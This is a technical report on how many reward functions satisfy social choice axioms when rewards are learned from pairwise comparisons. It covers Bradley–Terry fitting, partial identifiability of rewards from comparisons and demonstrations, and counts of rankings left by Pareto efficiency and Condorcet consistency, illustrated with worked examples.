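# How many reward functions satisfy social choice axioms when rewards are learned from pairwise comparisons

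## What does it mean to ask how many rewards satisfy the axioms?

A reward function assigns a number to each thing an AI system might do, with higher numbers for better choices. Developers of language models rarely write such a function by hand. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a function that gives the preferred responses higher numbers. They then train the model to produce responses that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of this procedure, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In robotics, people often compare trajectories (sequences of states and actions) instead of written responses. Here, "option" means either a response or a trajectory.

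The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. For a reward function r, it gives the probability that a person prefers option a to option b as

P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where ≻ means "ranks above". Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a gap of 1 in favour of a gives about 73%. Training looks for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) over all comparisons. Only differences between rewards enter the formula.

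Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair favour a over b. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to that pair alone sets the gap r(a) − r(b) at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 (own arithmetic). The gap is the same whether every annotator wavers and picks a six times in ten, or six annotators in ten firmly prefer a and the other four firmly prefer b. In the first case it estimates a reward the annotators share, but in the second there is no shared reward to estimate, and another method might have combined their conflicting preferences differently. This is why Halpern and colleagues treat reward learning from people who disagree as a form of preference aggregation, like voting. *Differential Voting* (2026) treats the choice of loss function, the formula that penalises wrong predictions, as the choice of voting method, so changing the loss changes the aggregation principle. In an idealised setting, Bradley–Terry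 training ranks options in the same order as the Borda count, a points-based voting method.

The mathematics is the same whether the voters are people or written principles. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, with each principle defining its own ranking of the responses.

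Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, judges voting methods by axioms. An axiom here is a precisely stated property that someone has defended as desirable, so people can reject it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argued for applying axioms to reward learning. They consider statistical estimation the natural tool when annotators are noisy observers of one truth, but think the axiomatic approach may suit better when annotators disagree because they hold different values.

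### Axioms that constrain a single profile

A profile is the list of everyone's rankings of the options. A reward function also induces a ranking, which orders the options from highest reward to lowest. Ge and colleagues define this with a weak inequality, so a reward function that assigns zero to every option counts as inducing every ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point this out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* and require strict inequalities instead, which is safer for counting reward functions.

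Nasipuri and colleagues also state the axioms directly as conditions on r. They list the profile's unanimous pairs, where every person ranks a above b, and its majority pairs, where more than half do.

Pareto efficiency, which much of this literature calls Pareto optimality, requires r(a) > r(b) whenever every voter prefers a to b. This is hard to object to, but it can rule out very few reward functions. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimous agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. With a thousand annotators, there may be no unanimous pair, and then every reward function satisfies the axiom. This is partly why they think the axiom matters more when the voters are a handful of principles.

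Condorcet consistency requires only that the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others by majority, receive the highest reward. If there is no Condorcet winner, the axiom imposes no constraint.

Pairwise majority consistency extends the idea to the whole ranking. At most one ranking can agree with the majority on every pair, and if that ranking exists and the reward class can produce it, it must be the output. The condition on the reward class matters because developers restrict the rewards they fit, for instance to linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an option's features. Nasipuri and colleagues give the example of three options with a single feature, at values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can only rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, so only two of the six possible rankings can be produced. A ranking is feasible if some permitted reward can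 produce it. Ge and colleagues include feasibility in their definition of pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy leave it out, so a linear method can fail their version on a profile where no linear reward could have passed.

Axiom definitions also differ in the kind of output they constrain. *What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025) uses voting rules that return a set of winners, and its Pareto axiom only keeps dominated options out of that set. The requirement for rewards is stricter because it covers every unanimous pair, including pairs near the bottom of the ranking. This matters for reward learning because training uses the whole reward scale.

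### Two example profiles

Two small profiles, with three people and four options, are enough to show most of what the axioms do.

| Person | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d | a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d |
| 2 | b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ d | b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ d |
| 3 | c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d | a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d |

In Profile 1, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner and no ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. Endriss and Schmidtlein use the same cycle without d as their example of a profile on which Pareto efficiency excludes nothing. Adding d in everyone's last place creates three unanimous pairs, so Pareto efficiency excludes any ranking that puts d above a, b or c.

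Profile 2 differs by one swap, with the third person now ranking a ahead of c, and this breaks the cycle. Option a beats b and c by two to one and d by three to nothing, so it is the Condorcet winner. Since b still beats c, the majority agrees with a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d on all six pairs.

Cycles are the less common case, at least among small random profiles. Endriss and Schmidtlein cite calculations by Gehrlein and Fishburn in which about 94% of all profiles with three voters and three options have a Condorcet winner. With four options and any odd number of voters, the share is at most about 89%. These figures weight every profile equally, but real annotators do not rank at random, so they are weak evidence of how often a real dataset contains a cycle.

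### Axioms that compare profiles

Anonymity requires that the output stay the same when people swap rankings with one another. Neutrality requires that renaming the options change the output only by the same renaming. One profile and one reward function are not enough to check either axiom, because checking also requires a second profile and knowledge of what the method would have produced there.

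Peter Fishburn drew this distinction in his 1973 book *The Theory of Social Choice*. Intraprofile axioms constrain the output one profile at a time, and interprofile axioms relate the outputs on different profiles. Endriss's 2024 lecture *What's in an axiom?*, which shares its title with the later paper, lists Pareto and Condorcet as intraprofile and anonymity as interprofile. Endriss and Schmidtlein then made the idea exact by fixing an axiom and a profile and collecting all the outputs that rules satisfying the axiom give on that profile. For Pareto efficiency, the collection excludes some outputs whenever the profile has a unanimous pair. For neutrality and anonymity, it contains every possible output on every profile. For example, a method that ignored the annotators and always returned the same reward would be anonymous, whatever that reward was.

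So neutrality alone excludes no reward on a given profile, but it excludes nearly all methods. Endriss and Schmidtlein measure an axiom's strength as the share of all possible voting rules that violate it. For three voters and two options, 6,561 rules return one or both options as winners. By their formula, only 81 of these are neutral, so neutrality has a strength of about 0.988. The paper gives 0.9375, which is the figure for rules that must always name a single winner. An axiom can therefore exclude many candidates when we count methods and none when we count rewards, or the reverse.

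*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) describes a related confusion between requiring a Pareto-optimal outcome and requiring a Pareto-efficient rule. A rule can produce a Pareto-optimal outcome on one profile and violate the axiom on another. Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training with linear rewards fails Pareto efficiency by constructing a profile on which it fails, but a reward fitted to another profile may still produce a Pareto-optimal outcome.

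Two interprofile axioms can together exclude many outputs even if neither excludes any alone. Suppose we rename a as b, b as c, and c as a in Profile 1. The first person's ranking becomes the second's, the second's becomes the third's, and the third's becomes the first's. Since this only rearranges the people, anonymity requires the output to stay the same. Neutrality requires the output to be renamed along with the options. Both can hold only if a, b and c have the same reward (own derivation). Any method that strictly ranks the options in Profile 1 must therefore favour some person or some option, even if only to break the tie. Endriss and Schmidtlein mention a similar impossibility for two voters and two options, where no rule that always names a single winner is both anonymous and neutral. The problem does not arise in Profile 2, which has no such symmetry.

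### What the data fix and what the axioms fix

The identified set contains all the reward functions that would fit the comparisons equally well even if a developer collected unlimited data. The term comes from econometrics. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls a quantity partially identified when data and assumptions rule out some of its logically possible values but leave more than one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyze partial identification of rewards in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). They model a data source as a function from rewards to data, and group two rewards together if the function gives the same data for both.

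Under the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed list of options, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the differences between rewards, so it doesn't change the probabilities. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical result that the rewards are unique up to this constant if the comparisons strongly connect the options, meaning that a chain of recorded wins leads from any option to any other. The two example profiles do not meet this condition because d never wins. The fit keeps improving as the reward of d falls, so no finite reward for d is best (own observation).

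The admissible set consists of all reward functions whose induced ranking satisfies the chosen axioms on a given profile. Because this definition assumes that everyone's rankings are already known, more comparisons cannot shrink the set, though another axiom might. Anyone who accepts the Bradley–Terry model as a description of how people choose must also accept the identified set, whereas accepting the admissible set depends on accepting the axioms, which is a matter of values.

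Neither set has to contain the other. If a reward is admissible and fits the data, stretching the gaps between the options' values without changing their order leaves it admissible, but it no longer fits the data. Ge and colleagues show that the best-fitting linear reward can place b above a even when every voter prefers a, which puts that reward outside the admissible set.

### Four measures of size

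The number of reward functions that satisfy the axioms is either zero or infinite, because if r satisfies them, so does every function that ranks the options in the same order, such as 2r. Comparing the size of this set with that of another therefore requires a measure other than a count.

The simplest measure is the number of strict rankings that satisfy the axioms. All the axioms above depend only on how a reward function orders the options, so reward functions that give the same ranking satisfy the same axioms. With m options there are m! strict rankings, which is 24 for the example profiles.

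A second measure is the share of reward space that the axioms leave, computed with a probability distribution over rewards because the space is unbounded and ordinary volume would not give a usable share. If the rewards of the m options are independent draws from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and every ranking is equally likely, because the draws are interchangeable. The share is then the number of rankings the axioms leave divided by m!. This equality can fail under other distributions. Take three options with features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a linear reward whose weights point in a uniformly random direction. All six rankings are feasible, but two of them take up a quarter of the directions each and the other four take up an eighth each (own calculation). A claim like "the axioms exclude 90% of rewards" therefore depends on the chosen distribution.

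Dimension counts the independent directions in which a reward can change without leaving the set. When the comparisons strongly connect the options, the Bradley–Terry identified set is a line, which has dimension 1, in a space of m dimensions. A condition such as r(a) > r(b) keeps only the rewards on one side of a flat boundary, as Ge and colleagues describe for the weights of linear rewards. That side still has m dimensions. A reward with no ties can change slightly in any direction without changing the ranking, so an admissible set that contains one still has all m dimensions, even if the axioms leave only one ranking (own inference).

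The remaining measure is spread, which is how much the resulting policies, or the welfare of the people affected, can differ when training uses different rewards from the set. A policy gives the probability of each response. In the standard formulation that Halpern and colleagues describe, training maximizes reward minus a penalty for distance from the base policy (the model before this stage), measured by KL divergence. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(βr), where β sets the weight on reward. Adding a constant to r cancels out, so every reward on the Bradley–Terry line leads to the same policy and the spread is zero.

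Skalse and colleagues use the term ambiguity tolerance when uncertainty about the reward is harmless because every candidate leads to the same result in a given application. But rewards in an admissible set can lead to different results. Suppose the base policy makes two responses equally likely and β = 1. A reward gap of 0.1 gives the better response a probability of 52.5%, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3% (own arithmetic), yet both rewards induce the same ranking and satisfy the same axioms. The choice of β matters just as much, since raising it to 50 gives 99.3% even with a gap of 0.1. The effect of such a shift on welfare also depends on how strongly each person feels about the two responses, which a profile of rankings does not record.

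## How much of one person's reward can comparisons and demonstrations determine?

Noisy choices can show how strongly someone prefers one option to another, which a ranking cannot, provided the noise has the form the model assumes. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of one person's reward function a developer could recover from several common kinds of data, if the developer could watch that person choose as often as necessary.

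The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task with several steps. It has finite sets of states and actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. Each transition from state s to state s′ by action a has a reward R(s, a, s′). The return G of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with each step's reward weighted γ times as much as the previous step's. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A fragment is a finite stretch of a trajectory.

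A data source is a function f from rewards to data. Skalse and colleagues group the rewards that give the same data and call this grouping the invariance partition of f. Each group is an identified set. Computing an optimal policy is also a function of the reward, g, with its own partition. The data are enough to compute an optimal policy if and only if f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), so that every group of f lies inside a group of g.

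The same test compares two data sources, f and g. Source f is no more ambiguous than g if every group of f lies inside a group of g, which is always the case when g's output can be computed from f's. Sometimes neither source meets this condition relative to the other, and a developer who combines the two then learns more than from either alone.

### Changes to a reward that some data cannot show

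Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each transition's reward, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a fragment of n steps, the added terms cancel except at the two ends, so the return changes by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Over an infinite trajectory, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). Since an agent cannot change where it started, potential shaping never alters which policies are optimal. Skalse and colleagues call the shaping k-initial if Φ has the same value k in every possible starting state. Shaping of this kind shifts the return of every trajectory by the same amount.

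S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the expected reward of any state–action pair. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 4 and 0 for the two transitions have an expected value of 2, and so do rewards of 2 and 2, or of 102 and −98. An agent deciding whether to take the action has no reason to treat these cases differently. A person comparing the two transitions would be indifferent between them if the rewards were 2 and 2, but would strongly prefer the first if they were 102 and −98.

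An optimality-preserving transformation can change rewards in any way that keeps the same best actions in every state. Formally, R₂ comes from R₁ by such a transformation if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Here Ψ(s) is the best expected return from s under the new reward. Take a task with one state, γ = 0.9, and three actions with rewards 3, 2 and 1. Changing these to 3, −50 and 2.9 satisfies the condition with Ψ = 30, because the left-hand side is 30 for the first action and −23 and 29.9 for the others (own arithmetic). The second action has become terrible and the third nearly as good as the first, but the first is still best.

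### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues model comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, using β times the return in place of the reward, where β measures how consistently the person picks the better fragment or trajectory. They call this Boltzmann noise.

They also consider three models of a person who demonstrates a task. An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s, a)), where A*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and then acting optimally, minus the best expected return available in s. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for acting randomly.

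The table gives the exact results. Its last column contains this report's own calculations for a task with 10 states and 4 actions in which every transition is possible, there is one starting state, and each state has a single best action.

| Data, in unlimited supply | Rewards that give the same data differ only by | Dimensions left open, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | changes to impossible transitions | 0 |
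| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | k-initial potential shaping, changes to unreachable transitions | 10 |
| Comparisons of lotteries over trajectories | the same, and multiplication by a positive constant | 11 |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy | potential shaping and S′-redistribution | 370 |
| Set of optimal policies | optimality-preserving transformations | 400 |

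The reward has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 dimensions, one for each combination of state, action and next state. S′-redistribution must preserve 40 expected values, one per state–action pair, so it leaves 360 dimensions free. Potential shaping adds 10 more, because Φ has one value per state. These 10 don't overlap with the 360, because shaping would leave every expected reward unchanged only if Φ(s) equalled γ times the expected Φ of the next state everywhere, and with γ below 1 only Φ = 0 satisfies that. A policy of either noisy kind can reveal the remaining 30 dimensions. Counting the policy's free probabilities gives the same number, since each of the 10 states has four action probabilities that sum to 1, so three per state are free.

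Knowing an optimal policy does not reduce the dimension of the set of possible rewards. If one action is strictly best in each state, it stays best under any small enough change to the reward. Admissible sets have full dimension for the same reason.

Most of the 370 open dimensions come from a choice of notation, writing the reward as R(s, a, s′). Many papers write R(s, a) instead, leaving out the next state. S′-redistribution then cannot change the reward, as Skalse and colleagues point out, and the reward has only 40 dimensions. The policy still determines 30 of them (own arithmetic). The same person demonstrating the same task can therefore leave 370 of 400 dimensions open or 10 of 40, depending on the notation, so the number of open dimensions is a poor measure of how much the ambiguity matters.

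Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a measure that avoids this problem. They proved that two rewards rank all policies the same way by expected return exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant, a question the 2023 paper had left open. They also built distances between rewards that ignore these three changes. To compute one, a developer replaces each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it by shaping and redistribution, rescales the representatives to length 1, and measures how far apart they are. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little return under the other, and a large distance guarantees that some policy choice loses a lot.

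Measured this way, the 370-dimensional identified set of an entropy-regularised policy has diameter zero, because every reward in it orders the policies identically. The set identified from optimal policies also has diameter zero if all actions are optimal in every state. But outside the trivial case of one state and two actions, some of these sets contain rewards that order the policies differently. Skalse and Abate expect the largest diameter to be large in most tasks, though they did not calculate it.

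The diameter is zero only for the task in which the person gave the demonstrations, and only if the model of the demonstrator is right. Skalse and Abate show that even a mild error in the assumed discount rate or transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that many early methods could ignore the ambiguity because every reward that fitted the data behaved like the true one in the intended application, and that problems arose when people reused the learned rewards elsewhere, such as in a new environment.

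### Why noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones

Comparisons from a person who makes mistakes can be more informative than comparisons from one who never does, because the error rate depends on the size of the gap between rewards. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives either z or 0 with equal probability, after which the task ends. If z = 3, the gamble is better, with an expected reward of 1.5. If z = 1.5, its expected reward is 0.75 and the safe action is better. A person who compares outcomes without error ranks z above 1 and 1 above 0 in both cases, so their comparisons don't determine which action is optimal. With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, the person prefers z to 1 about 88% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second (own arithmetic).

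For noiseless comparisons of fragments, Skalse and colleagues prove only bounds on which changes to the reward leave the data the same. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant does so in every task. At the other extreme, some tasks allow any change that preserves the order of the transitions' rewards and keeps zero rewards at zero. Ties can rule out some of these changes. In a task with one state and two actions worth 1 and 1 + γ, taking the first action twice is as good as taking the second once, and that tie fixes the ratio of the rewards. For noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories, they show that k-initial shaping and positive scaling leave the data the same, but they do not determine which other changes might.

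A developer can also learn the size of gaps from lotteries, by asking whether the person prefers a certain reward of 1 or a coin flip between rewards of z and 0. The answer separates the two cases above even without noise. Preferences over all such gambles determine the returns up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant, by the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. This assumes that the person evaluates gambles by expected return, but people often don't.

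Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible transition, including any additive constant. The proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero. If the person prefers the transition with probability P, its reward is log(P/(1 − P))/β. This requires asking someone whether one step is better than none, and few datasets contain such a question. When both fragments have the same number of steps, a constant added to every reward cancels out (own inference). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows why that matters in tasks that end on success or failure. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the exit. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes it +1, so the best policy becomes never to leave, but comparisons of equally long fragments stay the same (own example).

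Comparing whole trajectories avoids the problem when they all have the same infinite length, as in the setting of Skalse and colleagues. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates their result that noisy comparisons determine the returns up to a constant, and therefore the optimal policy, as long as the person can observe everything that happens.

### How much depends on the noise model

Skalse and colleagues say that their results for noisy comparisons rely very heavily on the precise form of the noise. The mildest departure from that form is that β is unknown. The choice probabilities then determine only the product of β and the reward, so the reward's scale cannot be recovered (own inference).

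Assuming the wrong noise curve does more damage. Suppose three options have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the person's errors follow a normal distribution, so that they choose correctly 84.1% of the time when the gap is 1 and 97.7% of the time when it is 2. Applying the logistic formula to these figures gives a gap of 1.67 for each neighbouring pair and 3.76 for the outer pair, but the outer gap should equal the sum of the other two, which is 3.34 (own arithmetic). No set of three rewards fits all three gaps. The inferred order is still correct, because the person picks the better option more than half the time in every pair. The wrong curve distorts the sizes of the gaps, which noiseless comparisons could not have determined anyway.

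Two papers from 2026 describe conditions under which comparisons don't determine even the order of a person's rewards. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that a person's choice reflects the reward gap multiplied by the attention paid to it, plus a default leaning towards one of the options. Let ℓ be the observed log-odds of choosing a over b. For any rewards and any attention level m ≥ 0, a default of ℓ − m(r(a) − r(b)) fits the observed choices exactly. If the person chooses a 73% of the time, then ℓ is about 1, and a reward that puts b ahead by 2 fits just as well with full attention (m = 1) and a default of 3 towards a (own arithmetic). Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger reward model removes this ambiguity.

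*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies several experts who share one reward but differ in reliability, including some who may label pairs backwards. If the developer does not know who is reliable, reversing the sign of every reward and of every expert's trust parameter leaves all the label probabilities unchanged. The paper's method settles the sign by starting training with equal trust in all experts, so that a reliable majority pushes the reward toward the correct sign. This is sensible, but it assumes that most experts are reliable, which the comparisons do not show.

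The attention model's result is a worst case because it allows the defaults to take any value, which is implausible. A developer could limit them by experiment, for instance by changing the order in which people see the responses, but the limits can't come from the comparisons themselves.

### Responses to a single prompt

A language model's reward usually scores a whole response y to a prompt x, so it doesn't depend on a sequence of states. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that in this setting, adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to the reward leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. With 1,000 prompts and four responses to each, the reward has 4,000 values, and comparisons can determine at most 3,000 differences, leaving one free constant per prompt (own arithmetic).

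These constants do not affect the KL-regularised policy, because it distributes probability among the responses to one prompt at a time. They matter to anyone who compares scores across prompts. If one response scores 3 and a response to another prompt scores 2, the comparisons are not evidence that the first is better. In a neural reward model, the relative level of the two scores comes from the model's architecture and training procedure (own inference).

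Comparisons determine rewards up to one constant per prompt only if they also connect all the responses to that prompt. Suppose people compare a only with b and c only with d, and they tend to prefer a and c. Each pair then has its own constant, and six of the 24 possible rankings fit these preferences (own count). Knowing the choice probability for any comparison between the pairs, such as b with c, leaves a single constant.

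With finite data, the recorded wins must also strongly connect the options, the condition *ResponseRank* cites. Lester Ford gave an equivalent condition in 1957, which requires that for every split of the options into two groups, each group has an option that has beaten one in the other group.

Comparisons can also connect options more or less strongly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines a connectivity degree, and its bound on the error in reward gaps is inversely proportional to that degree. For a fixed list of options, the degree corresponds to the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, a standard measure of how hard a network is to split in two. If four options form a chain and people compare only neighbours, the value is 0.195 when the comparisons are spread evenly. Spreading the same number of comparisons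 evenly over all six pairs raises it to 0.667, which makes the bound about 3.4 times smaller (own calculation).

Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on real data. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP, which had high connectivity to the test set, reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for HH-RLHF and 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF, which both had much lower connectivity. But HH-RLHF had nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and did slightly worse. With only four datasets, and test labels that came from another reward model, the evidence that higher connectivity goes with higher accuracy is suggestive at most.

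### A unique fit is not necessarily anyone's reward

All of these identification results assume that one reward produced the data. When people disagree, their pooled comparisons can still meet Ford's condition and give a fitted reward that is unique up to the usual constant, even if none of them has that reward.

Pukdee and colleagues give an exact test of whether a Bradley–Terry reward can match a set of choice probabilities. For three options, it implies that the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. Suppose two people each follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. One has rewards 4, 2 and 0 for a, b and c, and the other is indifferent between all three. If we pool their choices in equal numbers, the odds are 2.23 for a over b and for b over c, so the odds of a over c should be 4.97. They are actually 2.86 (own arithmetic), so no Bradley–Terry reward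 can match the pooled probabilities.

Training still returns an answer. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the observed ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. This weighting can affect the ranking. In Profile 1, which has a Condorcet cycle among a, b and c, comparing the three pairs equally often gives them all the same reward, although nobody is indifferent between them. If the annotators compare only a with b and b with c, the fit puts a above b above c, which is the first person's order, and predicts that a beats c 80% of the time, although a would actually win one time in three. Leaving out a with b instead produces the second person's order, and leaving out b with c produces the third's (own calculation). The fit is unique in each case, so the ranking depends on which pairs are chosen for comparison.

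With more data, training can converge even when no single reward fits the comparisons. In a synthetic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley–Terry probabilities so that no reward could match them, while keeping the closest-fitting reward the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward was about as close to that closest-fitting reward as it was when trained on the unaltered data. But its average error in predicting choices was 6.6 percentage points, against 2.8 on the unaltered data. A developer who checked only whether the reward had converged would have missed the difference. Checking the predicted probabilities pair by pair can reveal that no single reward fits, but not who disagrees with whom. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mix of preferences among the annotators.

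## How many rankings do Pareto efficiency and Condorcet consistency leave?

The axioms apply to people's rankings, so suppose a developer knows everyone's complete ranking of m options. Suppose also that the reward function can take any form, so it can produce all m! possible rankings. A reward function computed from features can often produce far fewer.

### Rankings that respect every unanimous pair

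If everyone ranks a above b and b above c, then everyone also ranks a above c. The unanimous pairs therefore form a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs undecided. A linear extension of this partial order is a complete ranking that keeps every unanimous pair in the same order. Pareto efficiency requires a reward function's ranking to do the same, so the Pareto-admissible rankings are the linear extensions.

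At least one such ranking always exists, because each person's own ranking is a linear extension. A reward function that copies one annotator's ranking and ignores everyone else therefore satisfies Pareto efficiency on every profile.

In Profile 1, everyone ranks d last, and no other pair is unanimous. Pareto efficiency therefore allows a, b and c in any order above d, which leaves 3! = 6 of the 24 rankings. The majority axioms remove none of these six because the majority preferences among a, b and c form a cycle. Profile 2 has the same unanimous pairs, so Pareto efficiency leaves the same six rankings. But Profile 2 also has a Condorcet winner, a, so Condorcet consistency keeps only the two of these rankings that start with a. Pairwise majority consistency keeps only a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d.

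Nasipuri and colleagues construct a third case, in which three people rank four options as w ≻ x ≻ y ≻ z, w ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x and z ≻ x ≻ y ≻ w. The three people don't all agree on any pair, so Pareto efficiency rules out no rankings. Option w beats each of the others by two to one, and x, y and z form a cycle below it.

| Axioms applied | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile with a cycle below the winner |
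|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Pareto efficiency | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| and Condorcet consistency | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| and pairwise majority consistency | 6 | 1 | 6 |

(The counts are this report's own.)

On its own, Condorcet consistency requires only that the Condorcet winner be ranked first, which leaves (m − 1)! rankings of m options, or one in every m. With 10 options, that is 362,880 out of 3,628,800. This requirement never conflicts with Pareto efficiency, because a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to each other option, so people can't all rank another option above it.

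Pairwise majority consistency is much stronger when it applies, but it doesn't apply if the majority preferences contain even one cycle. Suppose the majority puts seven of 10 options in a clear order at the top, and the last three form a cycle. The axiom then doesn't constrain the ranking, even of the first seven. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, the options split in exactly one way into an ordered series of groups. Each group is a single option or a cycle, and a majority prefers each option in an earlier group to each option in a later one. Respecting that order would leave six rankings in this example, while the axioms as stated leave 362,880 if no pair is unanimous (own calculation).

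### One dissenter can undo Pareto efficiency

Two people with opposite rankings disagree on every pair, so every majority vote is a tie and all m! rankings satisfy all three axioms.

Adding people to a profile can break unanimous agreement on a pair but cannot create it, so the Pareto-admissible set cannot shrink. If 999 people share one ranking, Pareto efficiency leaves only that ranking. If one more person joins with the reverse ranking, Pareto efficiency leaves all m! rankings, while pairwise majority consistency still leaves just one (own example).

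### A smaller share, but the same dimension

If the options' rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each ranking takes up 1/m! of reward space. Pareto efficiency then leaves 25% of it in both Profile 1 and Profile 2. In Profile 2, Condorcet consistency reduces this to 8.3% and pairwise majority consistency to 4.2%.

The dimension stays at four throughout, because small changes to a reward function without ties don't change its ranking. Multiplying all the values by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking either, so any nonempty admissible set contains an open cone, a region that extends outward from the origin and in which every point can move slightly in any direction without leaving (own derivation). With 10 options, the set of reward functions that produce a given ranking takes up less than a three-millionth of reward space but still has all 10 dimensions.

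The admissible set is also convex, because if two reward functions both rank a above b, so does any weighted average of them. A developer can therefore average several reward models that satisfy the axioms on a profile and get another that also satisfies them, though its ranking may differ from each of theirs.

### The number of unanimous pairs is a poor guide

Pareto efficiency can leave more rankings even when everyone agrees on more pairs, so the share of unanimous pairs can be a misleading measure of how much it constrains a reward. *Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders* (McDiarmid, Penman and Iliopoulos, 2016) gives an example with six options. If the unanimous pairs form two separate chains of three options, there are six such pairs, and they leave 20 rankings. If everyone agrees only on which option is best and which is worst, there are nine unanimous pairs, and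 they leave 24 rankings.

The difference grows with the number of options. Suppose two people rank 10 options that fall into two groups of five. If they agree on the order within each group but disagree about which whole group belongs on top, they agree on 20 of the 45 pairs. Pareto efficiency then leaves 252 rankings, one for each way of interleaving the two groups. If they instead agree on which group is better but order the members of each group in opposite ways, they agree on 25 pairs, yet Pareto efficiency leaves 5! × 5! = 14,400 rankings (own calculation, using the paper's formulas for these two patterns).

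Adding a unanimous pair to those a profile already has always removes some rankings, so a profile with more unanimous pairs than another can leave at least as many rankings only if it lacks some of the other's pairs. McDiarmid and colleagues prove that, for any fixed share of unanimous pairs other than none or all, the smallest possible number of remaining rankings grows exponentially with the number of options, m, while the largest is m! divided by a quantity that grows exponentially. Since m! grows faster than any exponential, knowing the share narrows the count very little when there are many options.

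### What random rankings leave

Social choice theorists often use a model called impartial culture, in which each person independently picks one of the m! rankings with equal probability. Under this model, n people all agree on a given pair with probability 2^(1−n). With 10 people and 10 options, the average number of unanimous pairs is 45/512, or about 0.09. In at least 91% of cases, therefore, no pair is unanimous, and Pareto efficiency rules out none of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. With 20 people, the average doesn't reach one until there are 1,025 options (own calculation).

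Small panels are different. Peter Winkler's *Random orders* (1985) began the study of partial orders formed by a fixed number of random rankings. For two people, an inequality proved by Sidorenko bounds how many rankings remain. *Geometrical techniques for estimating numbers of linear extensions* (1999) restates it for the partial order generated by two rankings and a complementary order that decides exactly the pairs the first leaves undecided. The number of linear extensions of one order times the number for the other is at least m!.

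Reversing the second person's ranking swaps the pairs the two people agree on with the pairs they disagree on, which produces such a complement. So at least one of the two rankings, the original or its reverse, leaves √(m!) or more rankings when paired with the first person's. At least half of all two-person profiles therefore leave at least that many, which is 1,905 for 10 options (own inference). Two random people can then rule out more than 99.9% of the rankings and still leave thousands.

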